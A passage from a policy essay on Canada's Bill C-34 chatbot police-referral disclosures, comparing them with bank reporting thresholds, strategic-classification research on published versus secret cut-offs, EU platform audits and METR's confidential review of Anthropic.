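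To prove that a description was false, an inspector would need the cases staff had dismissed as well as those they referred. Labs must keep all records "necessary to determine" whether they are complying with the Act. That arguably includes dismissed cases, because referrals alone don't show which rule a lab applies. But the Commission can decide by regulation which records labs may discard and how soon. The bill requires social media companies to preserve violent content for a year after they take it down, but it has no matching rule for chatbots.

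The plan has a similar gap on staffing. A lab must disclose the resources it devotes to its main duties under the Act, but those duties do not include calling the police, so the lab could leave out how many people review possible referrals.

Employees could fill some of these gaps. Anyone in Canada could make a submission to the Commission about how a company is meeting its duties, and an employee could ask the Commission to keep their identity secret. For example, an investigator who saw managers ignore the plan's criteria could report it this way.

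The bill would also give accredited research organisations access to company data, but they could request only data listed in an inventory attached to the plan, and the inventory leaves out what users and chatbots wrote to each other. A separate clause bars labs from giving researchers the circumstances of any police notification. Researchers therefore could not judge whether a lab had referred the right people, though they might be able to check whether it had counted its referrals correctly.

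The penalties are large enough to matter to a big lab. For a violation, the Commission could impose up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day it continued would count as a separate violation. If a company defied an order or misled the Commission, a court could fine it up to 20 million dollars or 5% of revenue. Companies could defend themselves by showing they had taken due care, and nobody could go to prison.

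The public might still learn little about the findings. The Commission's annual report must cover any inspections, but must leave out confidential information and the circumstances of police notifications. The Commission could name a company that committed a violation, but it would not have to publish a conclusion on whether each lab follows its criteria. A useful confidential auditor would publish that conclusion every year, including when the lab had followed its criteria.

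The full plans would at least leave a dated record of each lab's rule. If a lab described its old threshold in two different ways, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, it would have to explain the difference to the Commission, which would already have a description from the time. This would serve much the same purpose as a cryptographic commitment, if the plan were detailed enough and people trusted the Commission to keep it.

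### The Commission's guidance on calling the police

Outsiders could compare a lab's criteria with the Commission's guidelines, which must set out when a service should notify the RCMP, what information it should send and how. The Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner first. If it rejected any of the Privacy Commissioner's recommendations, it would have to tell the Commissioner why.

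In its guidance on what to send, the Commission could simply recommend that every referral include the chatbot's replies, which were allegedly missing in the Brazilian case.

Guidance on when to notify is harder to write. If the Commission repeats general phrases such as "serious risk", labs can claim to follow the guidance whatever they do. Detailed examples would help reviewers, but several labs might adopt the same ones, and evaders could then learn what many labs are looking for. The Commission could publish the principle and share worked examples with labs in confidence, although the bill does not mention this.

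### The objection to monitoring

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary legal organisation campaigning against the bill, objects to the monitoring itself. Its vice president, Luke Neilson, argued in an Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot rules that a service cannot identify every user who expresses a violent intention without examining a vast number of lawful conversations. People who know this may avoid asking about terrorism, crime or mental health, even when they have good reasons to ask.

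Section 51 cannot work unless software examines every message for a stated intention to hurt someone. Supporters of the bill could reply that a chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it, and that it could interrupt a dangerous conversation and suggest a crisis line without storing a flag or showing the conversation to anyone. The labs' existing systems, which pass flagged conversations to human reviewers, already intrude much further than section 51 requires. Supporters could also point to section 12, which says that services need not search proactively for harmful content, but this reply is weak because the bill defines "harmful content" as seven categories, and a user's stated intention to hurt someone may not fall into any of them.

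When Marc Miller, the minister responsible, announced the bill, he also tried to reassure people about their private messages, noting that it does not apply to apps such as WhatsApp or Signal, Cheng reported. The exemption does not cover chatbots, though some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend.

The Justice Centre is also concerned that chatbot referrals may give the police private communications for which they would otherwise need a judge's approval. Hannaford (2026) argued this in a longer report for the organisation, drawing on decisions of Canada's Supreme Court. In one, the court held that police need a warrant to obtain subscriber information from an internet provider, even if the provider would hand it over willingly. In another, it held that the state cannot avoid the constitutional limits on searches by getting intermediaries to collect what it could not lawfully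 collect itself.

It is less clear that those rulings would stop a company from approaching the police on its own initiative. Hannaford also overstated section 51 by writing that it makes services refer conversations to crisis services. The section requires a service to direct the user to crisis services, but does not require it to send the conversation to anyone. Still, the privacy concern is plausible. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill's effect on constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the main rights the bill engages. Such a statement identifies the issues but does not give an opinion on whether the bill is constitutional.

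Neilson's warning about incentives is harder to answer. He expects vague duties and heavy penalties to push companies into reporting false alarms to the police as a precaution. The bill creates no duty to call the police, so it sets no penalty for failing to do so. But the body that tells labs when they should notify the police could also fine them for other failings, and few companies would want to antagonize it.

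Lawsuits would add to the pressure. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warned that published plans could become "a roadmap for enforcement or class actions". If a lab published strict criteria and then failed to report an attacker, the victims' lawyers would quote the criteria in court. The lab could reduce that risk by referring more people to the police, and its plan would not reveal the harm to innocent users, because labs need not disclose how many referrals were false alarms.

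The ministerial review could reinforce this bias. The bill requires the review to analyse how effectively companies ensure that dangerous content is reported to the police, but does not specifically require it to examine how many harmless people they report. The minister could add that question, and would need an answer before recommending mandatory reporting.

Privacy is also why Geist prefers disclosure to mandatory reporting. In Geist's view, a duty to report private conversations would encourage corporate surveillance, whereas disclosure lets the public see what companies already do. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms could suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The social media duty to limit harmful content has a clause saying companies need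 not restrict expression unreasonably or disproportionately. Parliament could easily add a similar clause to the chatbot duties, which lack one.

### What Parliament would leave for later

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action by companies has not kept pace with the "scale, speed, and severity of online harms". Disclosure also has an advantage over an immediate duty to report. If Parliament fixed a threshold now, it would have to guess how many people that would send to the police, whereas three years of plans and referral counts would give it some evidence.

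The quality of that evidence would depend on rules that nobody has written yet. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told a parliamentary committee that the bill leaves 50 key decisions to be made later, 19 by cabinet and 31 by a Commission that does not yet exist. For chatbots, these include which services the law covers and how much detail a plan must contain. The Government of Canada (2026), in *Bill C 34 the Safe Social Media Act*, argues that leaving these decisions to regulations lets the Commission respond to new risks and technology.

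Flexibility makes sense for a list of warning signals, which would soon be out of date in a statute, but it is a poor reason to leave out basic facts about the process. Parliament could require every plan to give the number of flags, human reviews, dismissals and referrals, and the date of each change to the criteria. Those requirements would suit almost any technology and would help evaders very little. The Commission could add them by regulation, but that would give companies more opportunity to lobby against them.

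Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary made a related argument to the committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), Laidlaw wants the Act to require safety plans to cover addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation processes and interactive safeguards, so that companies know from the first day what the Commission expects. Laidlaw also advised delaying the age limit for social media until the Commission can examine companies' plans.

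AI safety advocates cautiously welcomed the bill. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it an "important first step" but said its effectiveness depends on the details (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants the government to go further on chatbots that flatter and agree with their users (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). This matters because a referral threshold doesn't stop a chatbot from encouraging a user before the threshold is reached. The bill requires services to reduce the risk of chatbots encouraging violence or manipulating users into emotional attachment, but it has no general rule against flattery.

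Labs cannot owe a plan until the Commission has written its rules, because a plan must cover a period set by regulation. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, during the House debate in October, cited government estimates that it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the Commission and have it make rules. If the bill passed in spring 2027, the first plans would be unlikely before the middle of 2028.

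By early December 2026 the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Miller told the committee on 1 December that he was open to amendments. MediaPolicy.ca reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which changes succeed. The age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech have dominated the debate and are likely to take up much of the committee's time when it returns.

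## Bank reporting: a published threshold beside secret ones

For decades, American banks have followed one reporting rule with a published threshold and another that depends on monitoring systems whose settings each bank keeps secret. Canada's bill would create a similar split for AI labs. Criminals have had plenty of time to respond to both bank rules, and researchers have measured some of the results.

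### The public line at $10,000

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, where investigators can search for it. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, the Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Since $10,000 then bought roughly what $75,000 buys now, the rule catches much smaller transactions than it used to. Filings have risen by about 62% since 2002. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and GAO concluded that the government could reduce the number of unused reports without making the reports less useful to the police.

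Because the threshold is public, people can argue about it. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties urged FinCEN's director to raise it, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). An amendment to the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years.

FinCEN has also tried lower thresholds near the Mexican border. In 2025 it told money transfer businesses in parts of California and Texas to report cash transfers of $200 or more. *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* reported that six months later the agency raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses". The $1,000 threshold still applied to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico in September 2026, according to Blankenship (2026), *FinCEN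 Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. If the $200 threshold had been a bank's internal setting, affected customers would not have known what to complain about.

### The crime of splitting deposits

Anyone who knows the reporting threshold can stay under it by splitting a large sum into smaller ones, a practice bankers call structuring or smurfing. FinCEN gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several days to avoid a report. By the mid-1980s this was a recognised weakness of the law, and Congress made structuring a crime in 1986.

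The offence depends on the customer's purpose, so the cash may come from a legal source. GCEFCU's *Why is my financial institution asking me for identification and personal information*, a credit union's page for its members, gives the example of a man with $15,000 from selling his truck. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, and it doubles if the sums exceed $100,000 in a year or the customer is breaking another law. Spreading deposits across banks or days does not avoid the offence, because the regulation covers transactions that never pass $10,000 "at any single financial institution on any single day", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*.

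Congress thus made avoiding the report riskier than triggering it. A 2015 indictment alleged that Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew $50,000 at a time until bank staff asked about it, then switched to withdrawals below $10,000. He later pleaded guilty to structuring.

Banks find the simple version of this trick easy to catch. Their software checks the size and frequency of deposits across branches. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a paper for a central bank conference in the Bahamas, describes the resulting paperwork as something of a "nuisance". But these checks also flag innocent customers. A shop that takes in $9,500 a day can look like it is laundering money, and Anthony (2026), testifying to Congress for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that banks report customers as suspicious merely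 because a transaction was below $10,000.

An AI lab could not rely on a similar law, because everyone chooses their words and it would be very hard to prove that someone chose them to avoid a classifier. A lab can still treat some avoidance as a warning. For example, the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a new account after a ban for violence.

### The secret rules behind suspicious activity reports

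Banks must also generally report any suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The law largely lets them decide what is suspicious. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, describe how software raises alerts and bank officers dismiss them or report them to the authorities, a process that closely resembles the one at AI labs. Each bank sets its own confidential alert thresholds, and the authorities give little feedback on the design. Many systems still rely on simple cut-offs. Another version of the paper, *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), adds that banks generally set their secret thresholds below the public $10,000 line, so a customer who stays just under that line may still trigger an alert.

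The public threshold sets a minimum that every bank must meet and that examiners can check without much judgement, while the secret ones catch people who have adapted to it. Labs have something like the secret thresholds but nothing like the public one. No simple, measurable event obliges a lab to send a report, and it is hard to think of a trigger for violent speech that would not also flag novelists and worried parents.

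### What people do when they know the line

Cryptocurrency exchanges provided an unusually clean test. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, told countries to make exchanges check the identity of customers who traded at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted that threshold, others required checks on every customer, and a few had no rule yet.

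Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, collected trade data directly from exchanges over two months in 2020. For each group of exchanges, Nershi fitted a smooth curve to trade sizes, leaving out trades just below the threshold, to estimate how many trades to expect there. Among exchanges that used the threshold, most groups had two to eight times as many trades just below it as expected. One Estonian exchange had nearly 59 times as many. Exchanges that checked everyone, or nobody, had no such excess. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold during the study, the share of trades just below it rose there but did not change on unregulated exchanges.

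The check was free and customers had to pass it only once, yet many changed their trades to avoid it. Nershi could not tell which were criminals and which simply disliked handing over their documents. Exchanges were also supposed to notice such patterns and respond, but the excess of trades just below the threshold persisted, so publishing a threshold seems to do the most damage where nobody monitors the activity just below it.

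Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern below supposedly secret thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. They compared the distribution of amounts in about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another with a smooth curve. If criminals had learned the thresholds, there should have been too many transactions just below them and too few just above. The team found neither. The bank later dropped one of the thresholds, and the amounts in the months before and after did not differ significantly, except in longer comparisons that overlapped with a Covid lockdown.

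This is a rare published test of a secret rule, and it revealed very little about the rule. The paper names the bank but not the types of transaction, and its simulations use false thresholds so that readers cannot work out the real ones. A smooth distribution suggests that the thresholds had not leaked, but it cannot show that they were well chosen. The test would also miss launderers who stayed far below the thresholds, because they would have left no bulge.

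An auditor could run the same test on a lab's classifier scores, looking for a cluster of conversations just under the cut-off. The test would probably miss any evaders because there would be too few of them. In the simulations, it could detect splitting that affected 0.5% of transactions, but at 0.1% it failed on the smaller data set. Real threats are far rarer than that in the invented example of a lab with 100 million conversations, where they make up only one in a million.

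### Examiners and the TD Bank case

Banks show their secret rules to government examiners. An examiner can ask which transactions the software covers, how the bank chose its thresholds and who approved changes to them. The examiner can then reread a sample of alerts, including those that staff dismissed. Many banks also test a threshold by reviewing transactions just below it. If these are suspicious, the threshold is too high.

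Reporting is a matter of judgement under the examination manual that US banking agencies share. Examiners are told to focus on how a bank makes its decisions, and not to criticise it for failing to report a case unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. They keep most of their findings confidential, so the public sees only totals and, in serious cases, a formal order. According to GAO, the agencies cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year from 2015 to 2018 for violations of the reporting law, though few of these involved weaknesses in a bank's overall compliance programme. An evader would learn nothing useful from that figure, and customers would learn little about their own bank, because the figure doesn't identify any banks.

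TD Bank, then the tenth largest in the United States, went through such examinations for years. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to run an inadequate compliance programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said that from January 2018 to April 2024 the bank had failed to monitor about 92% of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion. Its monitoring system left out most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts. From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no monitoring rules and made no material changes to existing ones, while executives held its compliance budget flat.

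Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One of them deposited cash openly and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank reported those deposits, but more than 500 of the reports did not name the man making the deposits, so even the public $10,000 rule produced bad information.

Federal regulators and the bank's own internal auditors had the access they needed, and had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring programme. Regulators had already fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme. But they did not make the bank fix the programme, and because examination findings are confidential, customers, investors and journalists could not add pressure.

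Most of the money behind the 92% figure was surely legitimate, and much of it may have been low-risk. But a sample of alerts would never have revealed the problem, because the software raised no alerts on transactions it did not scan. A lab could have a similar gap if its classifier skipped voice chats or certain languages. Before rereading any flags, an auditor should therefore ask what share of all conversations the classifier scans. The lab could safely publish that overall share, but a list of what the classifier skips would help evaders.

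### What a published cut-off costs

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard theory of how people respond to a known rule. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

In the model, an institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives each person either the decision they want (+1) or the one they do not (−1). A person with features *x* can change them to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), and does so when the gain exceeds the cost:

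*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) > *c*(*x*, *x′*).

Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a person will make the change if it costs less than 2. The institution wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything. It chooses its rule first and can anticipate their response.

Suppose a lab escalates every conversation with a risk score of 0.80 or more, and users who know this can lower their score by up to 0.10. They can bring a conversation that would have scored 0.85 down to 0.75 and avoid escalation, but one that would have scored 0.95 can only fall to 0.85 and is still escalated. The lab therefore misses the threats that would have scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

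The lab can get them back by lowering the cut-off to 0.70, which is the old cut-off minus the distance users can move. Hardt and colleagues proved that this kind of shifted cut-off is the best response for a broad class of cost functions. For general cost functions, even finding a close approximation to the best rule can be computationally intractable. In an experiment on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

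The shift has a downside that depends on what innocent users do. The table assumes 100 real threats, of which 60 would score at least 0.90, 30 between 0.80 and 0.90, and 10 between 0.70 and 0.80. It also assumes 2,000, 8,000 and 40,000 harmless conversations in those ranges, respectively.

| Invented case | Threats escalated | Harmless conversations escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 0.80, nobody adapts | 90 | 10,000 |
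| Line at 0.80, evaders adapt | 60 | 10,000 |
| Line at 0.70, evaders adapt | 90 | 50,000 |
| Line at 0.70, everybody adapts | 90 | 10,000 |

If the lab keeps its threshold where it is, it misses 30 threats. If it moves the threshold and only evaders adapt, it catches all 30 but escalates 40,000 more harmless conversations, or about 1,300 for each threat. The last row shows the outcome in the model, where everyone knows the rule and responds to it. Innocent users with scores just above 0.70 tone down what they write and avoid escalation. This takes effort and means censoring themselves, which the Justice Centre also feared people would do under Canada's bill.

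Most innocent people would never think of adjusting a risk score, so the third row is much more realistic than the fourth. Fewer evaders might adapt, too. If only six of the 30 did, the lab would miss six threats by leaving the line where it is, and moving it would not seem worthwhile.

The model also depends on how much an evader loses by changing their behavior. If spammers delete a malicious link from a message, the message is useless to them. Similarly, someone who wants a chatbot's help with an attack may get worse help by being vague about it. But someone who is only talking about their plans loses almost nothing by stopping.

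### When secrecy hurts the institution

Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy was a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens in between, when an institution expects gaming and shifts its rule accordingly but keeps the rule secret, so that people have to guess. They defined the price of opacity as the institution's error rate when people respond to their guess, *f̂*, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule, *f*:

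price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

If the price is positive, the institution would make fewer mistakes by publishing. Ghalme and colleagues looked at the people who would get the decision they want if they knew the rule, but miss out because they guess wrongly. Let *E* be their share of the population. Some of them deserve to miss out, and in those cases secrecy corrects a mistake. But these are all people whom the published rule would have misjudged, so their share cannot exceed its error rate. It follows that

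price of opacity ≥ *E* − 2 err(*f*, *f*).

So secrecy certainly hurts the institution when *E* is more than twice the error rate of the published rule.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform, by simulating applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096 results. Roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have succeeded with full knowledge of the rule failed when they had very little information, and people with few connections did worst. The price of opacity can also be negative, as in an artificial example in the paper where secrecy helped.

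*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) likewise identified a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from making its algorithm transparent.

The price of opacity is positive in the table above. With the line at 0.70, the lab makes 40,000 more mistakes when harmless users don't know the rule than when everybody does. But this count treats a missed attacker and an unnecessary review as equally bad, which may be reasonable for loans but is not for threats to life. Most chatbot users also have no reason to study a lab's rule, unlike borrowers, who have a strong reason to study a lender's. So the result does not establish that labs should publish their cut-offs. It does give a reason to avoid rules that are only half secret, because innocent users fare worst in the row where only evaders have learned the line.

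### Announcing enforcement or hiding it

The theory so far assumes that the institution can check everyone. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considered what to do when it cannot, using the example of police who want to stop speeding.

If police hide two patrols among ten roads and fine speeders $300, a speeding driver faces a 20% chance of a fine on any road, or $60 on average. That deters drivers who gain $40 from speeding, but not those who gain $100. If most drivers gain $100, the police would do better to announce where the patrols are and make at least those two roads safe. Hiding the patrols therefore works only when the average penalty is enough to deter people; otherwise, announcing them works better. Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams, arguing that students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test will cover, while able students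 learn more when the standard is vaguer.

Lazear's reasoning favours announcing the threshold, since a person planning a murder is presumably hard to deter. However, a driver who slows down is no longer dangerous, whereas an evader who stops typing about an attack may still carry it out, and the lab will have lost its only sign of it. Announcing the threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop people from using a chatbot to prepare violence, but much less sense if the aim is to find them.

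*Behavioral responses to fines* (Ferro, 2026) reports that Bogotá posts its speed limits and makes its speed cameras highly visible, but drivers get tickets at a different speed, which they don't know. OpenAI similarly publishes its ban on threats but not its referral criteria.

### Which facts an evader can use

Institutions often defend secrecy by saying that people would game any rule they could see. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) called such blanket claims overblown. They argued that the danger depends on how closely the facts used in a rule match what the rule is meant to measure, how easily people can change those facts, and whether changing them leads to wrong decisions.

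The $10,000 threshold fails on every count because a deposit's size is weak evidence of whether the money is criminal, customers can change it at will, and they can avoid the report by splitting a deposit. A lab's list of warning phrases would do almost as badly, since an evader can replace one phrase with another and remain just as dangerous.

Other parts of a lab's rule are harder to get around. For example, the rule might give weight to a user's earlier bans for violence. Users cannot erase that record, though they can try to escape it with a new account, so publishing the criterion would do little harm if the lab were good at recognising people who return. Another criterion might be that the user has obtained a weapon. It is less clear whether the lab should publish this one, because an evader can easily hide having a weapon, even though giving it up would usually make them less dangerous.

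Facts about the process, such as revision dates and staffing, are not inputs to the rule. Cofone and Strandburg concluded that it will often be possible to design disclosure that benefits society, and these facts are an obvious place to start. The number of reviewers is a partial exception, since a lab that disclosed a very small number would reveal that it could be overwhelmed.

### How secret rules leak

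An institution reveals something about a secret rule each time it applies it. If someone can see that one case got through and a similar one did not, they know that the threshold lies between them. With enough cases, they can approximate the rule without reading it. People can also pool their results. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected people's credit records to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

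The steps in a lab's escalation process reveal information to users at very different rates. A refusal reveals it fastest because it is immediate and carries no penalty, though it reveals more about the model's limits than about the threshold for human review. A ban reveals more, but the user loses their account. A police referral reveals almost nothing until officers arrive. Human judgement and delay also make the threshold harder to infer, because two reviewers may treat the same conversation differently, and a user who is banned after a week of messages cannot tell which ones led to the ban.

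Banks cannot legally discuss whether they have filed a suspicious activity report, as Lincoln Daily News noted in its coverage of the Hastert case. This silence slows the leak of their secret thresholds. A lab could also stay silent about police referrals with little loss of fairness, since the police will have to explain themselves if they act. Silence about bans is harder to defend, because users need reasons to appeal.

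Staff can leak a rule as well. Jensen and colleagues pointed to several cases of bank employees helping criminals, and warned that confidential thresholds can create a false sense of security. A lab that relies on secrecy should assume that its rule will eventually become known, change it from time to time, and keep a dated record of each version.

### What random review changes

A lab can also make its rule less useful to evaders who learn it. For example, it could send a random 5% of conversations scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 to a human reviewer, instead of ignoring everything below 0.80. An evader who knew the exact cut-off would still not know whether a particular conversation in that range would be reviewed.

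In the invented example, where 30 threats have slipped into that range among 40,000 harmless conversations, reviewers would read about 2,000 conversations and could expect to find one or two of the threats. This would catch few people directly, but if reviewers recognise a threat when they read it, the lab would have a 79% chance of finding at least one and learning that its threshold was missing threats. The count would also give an outside auditor some evidence of what the lab misses, as random audits do for tax authorities.

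Random review deters people only if being caught is very bad for them. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names audit risk as the element missing from the standard model, and it is easy to add. Let *g* be what an evader gains by escaping escalation, *c* the cost of adapting, *q* the chance of a review and *L* the extra penalty for getting caught. Adapting is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* > *c*.

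If *g* is 10 and *c* is 2, a 5% chance of review deters the evader only when *L* is more than 150, or 15 times the gain. If the penalty only equals the gain, the lab would have to review over 40% of these conversations. But even at 5%, someone who has 20 such conversations has a 64% chance of at least one review.

Concentrating enforcement may help when spreading it thinly deters nobody. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, random bursts of intense surveillance. A lab could review every conversation near the threshold in one randomly chosen week out of twenty, which would take about as much work as reviewing one in twenty of them every week. It would have to announce each crackdown to deter evaders, but would do better to keep quiet if it wanted to measure how many threats it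 was missing.

It is acceptable to choose at random which conversations a human reviewer reads, since most of the people affected will never notice. Choosing at random whom to report to the police would be indefensible, because two users who wrote the same thing should get the same treatment. Random selection also lets a lab blame any missed case on the draw, so an auditor would need to confirm that the lab really drew its sample at random and that reviewers read every conversation in it.

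## Confidential auditors: EU platform audits and METR's review of Anthropic

Someone outside the lab has to see the sample to confirm that the lab drew it at random and read every conversation in it. A confidential auditor could do this and publish only a judgement. The European Union already requires confidential audits of the largest online platforms. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examine secret data about the pace of Anthropic's research.

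### The yearly audit of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Under Article 37, the companies that run these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and not influence the result.

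The Act also tries to keep the auditor independent. The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterward. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The Commission's 2024 rules on audit methods require auditors to reach each conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. Auditors can question staff, inspect computer systems and test algorithms. If they cannot audit something, they must explain why.

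One of the audited duties is close to a police referral. Article 18 requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The crime need not be imminent, so staff who thought an attack likely but not imminent would still have to report it. Canada's bill would instead require labs to describe when they call the police.

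The duty applies only once the company "becomes aware" of the information, and a company with too few reviewers becomes aware of fewer threats. To spot this, an auditor would need to see the flags that staff dismissed and the ones that nobody opened.

### What an audit opinion tells the public

Auditors grade a platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a faulty advertising archive can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores death threats, so the number of negative opinions is a poor measure of how well platforms moderate content. Readers have to look up the conclusion on the duty they care about.

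Even a positive conclusion may not mean much, because the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to measure its own compliance. An auditor who finds them weak can say so in the comments and still give a positive grade. If a lab's benchmark were "reviewers open every high-priority flag within a week", an auditor could confirm that the lab met it, even though a week is far too long to wait when the flag is for a threat of violence.

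Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. A company may remove confidential information before publishing, along with anything that could create a serious security weakness, undermine public security or harm users. A lab could probably remove its escalation threshold on these grounds, but it would have to send the complete report to the Commission and a national regulator and explain the cuts. Evaders would see only the published version, and the Commission and regulator could check whether the lab had used security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing finding.

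If any of the auditor's conclusions is not fully positive, the company must also set out within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or justify not doing so. An outsider can then compare one year's promises with the next year's findings.

The Commission uses both audits and its own investigations. In October 2025, after Meta's first audit reports were public, it announced a preliminary finding from its own investigation that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. A confidential audit is more useful when a regulator can investigate the same matter with its own staff.

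### Whether the audits reach ChatGPT

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is far above the 45 million threshold, but the audit duty applies only after a formal designation, which the Commission was still considering in early 2026. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the first audit is due within a year after that. Even if the Commission had designated ChatGPT at the start of 2026, OpenAI would have had until 2027 to complete its first audit.

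The type of designation also matters because Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. ChatGPT stores conversations, so it arguably qualifies, but the Commission could designate only its search feature. OpenAI would then face a yearly audit that might not cover its police referrals.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

In the EU system, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. A firm that issues a harsh opinion may lose that client the following year and deter others. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), while the law was still a proposal, that a small number of very rich clients could capture the firms that audited them. Most platforms hired large accounting and consulting firms for the first round of audits.

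*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when polluters no longer choose and pay their auditors. Under the existing system, factories hired auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

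The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much central payment would achieve on its own. Judging whether a threat is credible is also less clear-cut than measuring smoke, so it is harder to catch a lenient auditor by repeating the check. Still, the EU could adopt much of this design fairly easily. The Commission already charges large platforms a supervisory fee, and a similar fee could pay for auditors that the Commission assigns.

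### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research, and METR wanted to know how close the company was to it. The review had nothing to do with dangerous users or police referrals, but it is relevant here because METR had to publish a judgement based largely on evidence it could not show to readers.

Anthropic argued for this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions". A lab could make almost the same argument for a confidential audit of its referral threshold.

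Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It could therefore check Anthropic's interpretation of the measurements more easily than their accuracy.

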